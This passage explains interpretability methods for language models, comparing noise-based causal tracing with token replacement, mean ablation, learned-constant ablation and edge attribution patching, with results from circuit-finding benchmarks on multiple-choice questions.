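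| Sentences about John and Mary | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads with noise, 7 with replacement, 7 in common |
| Addition and subtraction | GPT-J | Effect up to 4 times more concentrated with replacement |
| Multiplication | GPT-J | Nearly the same |
| Completing a description of Python code | Four-layer model | 7 helpful heads with noise, 4 with replacement, 3 in common |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads with noise, 5 with replacement, 3 in common |

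The head counts use logit difference, and those for the Python task cover only the final token. Zhang and Nanda describe the two lists for the year task as mostly disjoint, which is a little strong, since noise found three of the five heads that replacement found. They are right, though, that the two methods often disagree and that neither gives sharper results on every task.

Part of the sharp peak for facts came from restoring several layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, patching single MLPs gave only a weak peak. Patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Several layers may together have an effect that none has alone, so a window's score doesn't measure the effect of the layer at its centre.

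Which tokens were damaged also mattered. In the results above, the John and Mary sentences were changed at the second "John". When Zhang and Nanda changed the first mentions of both names instead, noise and replacement detected the same five heads by logit difference. All five attend to the names and directly raise or lower their logits, and the earlier change had missed two of them. In multiple choice, whether the damage is to the question or the letters could similarly matter more than whether it consists of noise or other words.

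Noise did have one advantage in that task, because it left the correct name with a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for replacement. This made it possible to find the head that lowers the name's logit by measuring probability, which had not worked with replacement.

### Activations outside the normal range

The main worry about noise is that it gives the model inputs unlike any it met in training. The size of the change is easy to estimate. Suppose each number in an embedding varies around zero with standard deviation s, and the noise is three times as large:

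standard deviation of the sum = √(s² + (3s)²) ≈ 3.2s

The damaged vector is then about three times as long as a real token's vector. Its cosine similarity with the original is about 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The model rescales vectors before each layer uses them, which corrects the length but not the direction.

Smaller noise would stay closer to real tokens but remove less information. With noise of standard deviation s, the cosine similarity would be about 0.71. Meng and colleagues found that noise of this size changed the answer too little for tracing. When they used noise with the same average and correlations as real embeddings, the total effects were smaller than with the standard noise but large enough to trace.

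Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of damage inside GPT-2 Small. On normal sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise added, they split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). On its own, this is as ambiguous as the even split in Gemma, because a model that can't detect which name came twice has no basis for favoring either.

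In a more convincing test, the researchers restored the outputs of the earlier heads that guide the copying heads' attention. After token replacement, this brought back the whole logit difference (a recovery of 1.04). After noise, the recovery was only 0.49 and the copying heads' attention did not return to normal, so the model still couldn't use the restored information properly. Noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear to harm it when the researchers measured probability. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

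These experiments used models of up to about 6 billion parameters. Later work is divided. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) tried standard noise tracing on models that answer questions about images. The standard method found no important states, even with windows of ten layers, but the paper's own version of tracing found them in early layers with a window of one layer.

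Noise has worked better on text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring states had the most effect at the last subject token in early to middle layers and at the answer position in late layers, much as in GPT-2 XL. A gradient method identified the same early site, and disabling MLPs confirmed the range of layers. Because these methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than a noise trace alone.

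Researchers still use noise at the original strength. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) uses it to help trace how irrelevant context affects an answer, and *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses large embedding noise when the aim is to locate stored knowledge.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible, but accept noise where the tokens can't be aligned or there is no suitable substitute. Many exam questions meet one of these conditions, and noise works for them because it leaves every token in place however long the options are. The model also has to answer only one prompt correctly, so researchers need to discard fewer questions. With ten draws of noise, however, a sweep over 32 layers and 50 tokens takes 16,000 patched runs instead of 1,600.

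*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) damages the options without adding noise. It takes a two-option question about an image and replaces both options with wrong options from another question, matched for length in tokens. In the salmon example, this would mean listing four colours, none of them pink. The options are still real words, but, as with noise, no letter is correct, so a researcher would still need a measure that works without a rival answer.

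### Averages and learned constants

Adding noise to the embeddings corrupts the input, and the effects spread through the model. A researcher can instead replace one component's output and measure how much worse the model does. This disrupts a clean run, so it tests whether the component was necessary.

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. Choosing that set is much like choosing a counterfactual. Averaging over the four orders of the salmon question blurs the answer's position but keeps "pink", while averaging over all the colour questions blurs both.

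An average can be a state that no prompt produces. Suppose a head outputs −1 on half the prompts and +1 on the other half, and a later component squares this value, always getting 1. Replacing the head's output with its average, 0, changes the result to 0, so the head seems to matter. Replacing it with the value from another prompt still gives 1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that, in general, mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many real activations.

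But a real activation from another prompt can mislead the model. If a head normally passes on "fourth" and the replacement says "third", the patch has removed the right information and added wrong information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the second part spoofing. To avoid it, the paper proposes a learned constant:

a\* = the constant a that gives the lowest average loss when it replaces the component's output

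A constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular question. By definition, a\* does no more harm than zero or the mean, and the paper proves that it also does no more harm than resampling.

For example, suppose a model gives 97% probability to the letter it is pointed to and 1% to each of the others. If the pointer comes from a randomly chosen prompt, it is wrong three times in four, and the average loss is:

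¼ × (−ln 0.97) + ¾ × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 3.46

If some constant leaves the model with 25% on each letter, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The extra 2.07 comes from pointing the model to wrong letters, and does not measure how much the model relied on the pointer. Pointing to a wrong letter is the purpose of a patch meant to move an answer from one letter to another, and is a problem only when the aim is to measure what a component contributes.

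### Finding circuits with each replacement

Mueller and colleagues compared counterfactuals, means and learned constants as ways to find circuits for multiple choice. They used *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching every connection without running each patch. It is a form of attribution patching, which Nanda introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching. For a connection from component u to component v:

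estimated effect = (replacement output of u − original output of u) · gradient at v

The gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes as v's input changes. With a counterfactual prompt, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections the model has. The replacement output can also be a mean or a learned constant.

Attribution patching assumes that the effect grows linearly with the change in activation. Suppose a head's attention to the right letter is σ(6), or 99.8%, and the patch would change the 6 to −6. The sigmoid is almost flat at 6, so the estimated drop is 3 percentage points, while the real drop is 99.5. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. Taking gradients at several points between the original and patched states reduces the problem.

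Mueller and colleagues scored the circuits by *circuit-model distance*, the CMD measure from the benchmark's circuit track:

distance = ∫ |1 − faithfulness(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit, and lower is better. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would score about 0.75, because the largest circuit tested below the full model has half the connections and the benchmark draws a straight line from there to 1. Random circuits score close to that:

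| Replacement used to find the circuit | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | Gemma-2 2B, colours | Llama-3.1 8B, colours | Gemma-2 2B, ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Learned constant | 0.11 | – | – | – | – | – |
| None (random circuit) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

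Counterfactuals do best in every column, although their lead almost disappears on ARC Challenge, the harder subset of the science questions. Learned constants take too long to compute for the larger models. For Qwen on the colour questions, learned constants come much closer to counterfactuals than means do.

Exact patching of each connection, again with counterfactuals, scored only 0.36 on the same questions, far worse than the approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples. Testing connections one at a time, even exactly, can also fail to predict the effect of changing many together.

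### An evaluation that favours counterfactuals

The comparison is biased toward counterfactual replacements because the benchmark uses them to score every circuit, whichever replacement the search used. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals are expected to score better, since a search that uses them resembles the evaluation.

The bias could penalise a circuit for including components that the model uses. Suppose the evaluation uses reordered prompts, so leaving out a head that carries "pink" barely lowers a circuit's score. A search that uses averages over all the colour questions may include this head, because the colour varies across those questions. The head's connections then take up space in the circuit without raising its score.

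The benchmark includes one test that avoids this bias. It uses a small transformer trained to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary using a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method ranks that circuit's connections above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with learned constants and 0.73 with counterfactuals. This reverses the order for multiple choice, though the gaps are small and a more refined gradient method scored 0.81 with counterfactuals.

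For multiple choice, where nobody knows the true circuit, a fairer comparison would score every circuit with each kind of replacement. If each circuit did best under the kind used to find it, the published scores would mainly reflect whether the search and the evaluation used the same kind. If circuits found with counterfactuals did best under both means and counterfactuals, there would be good reason to prefer them.
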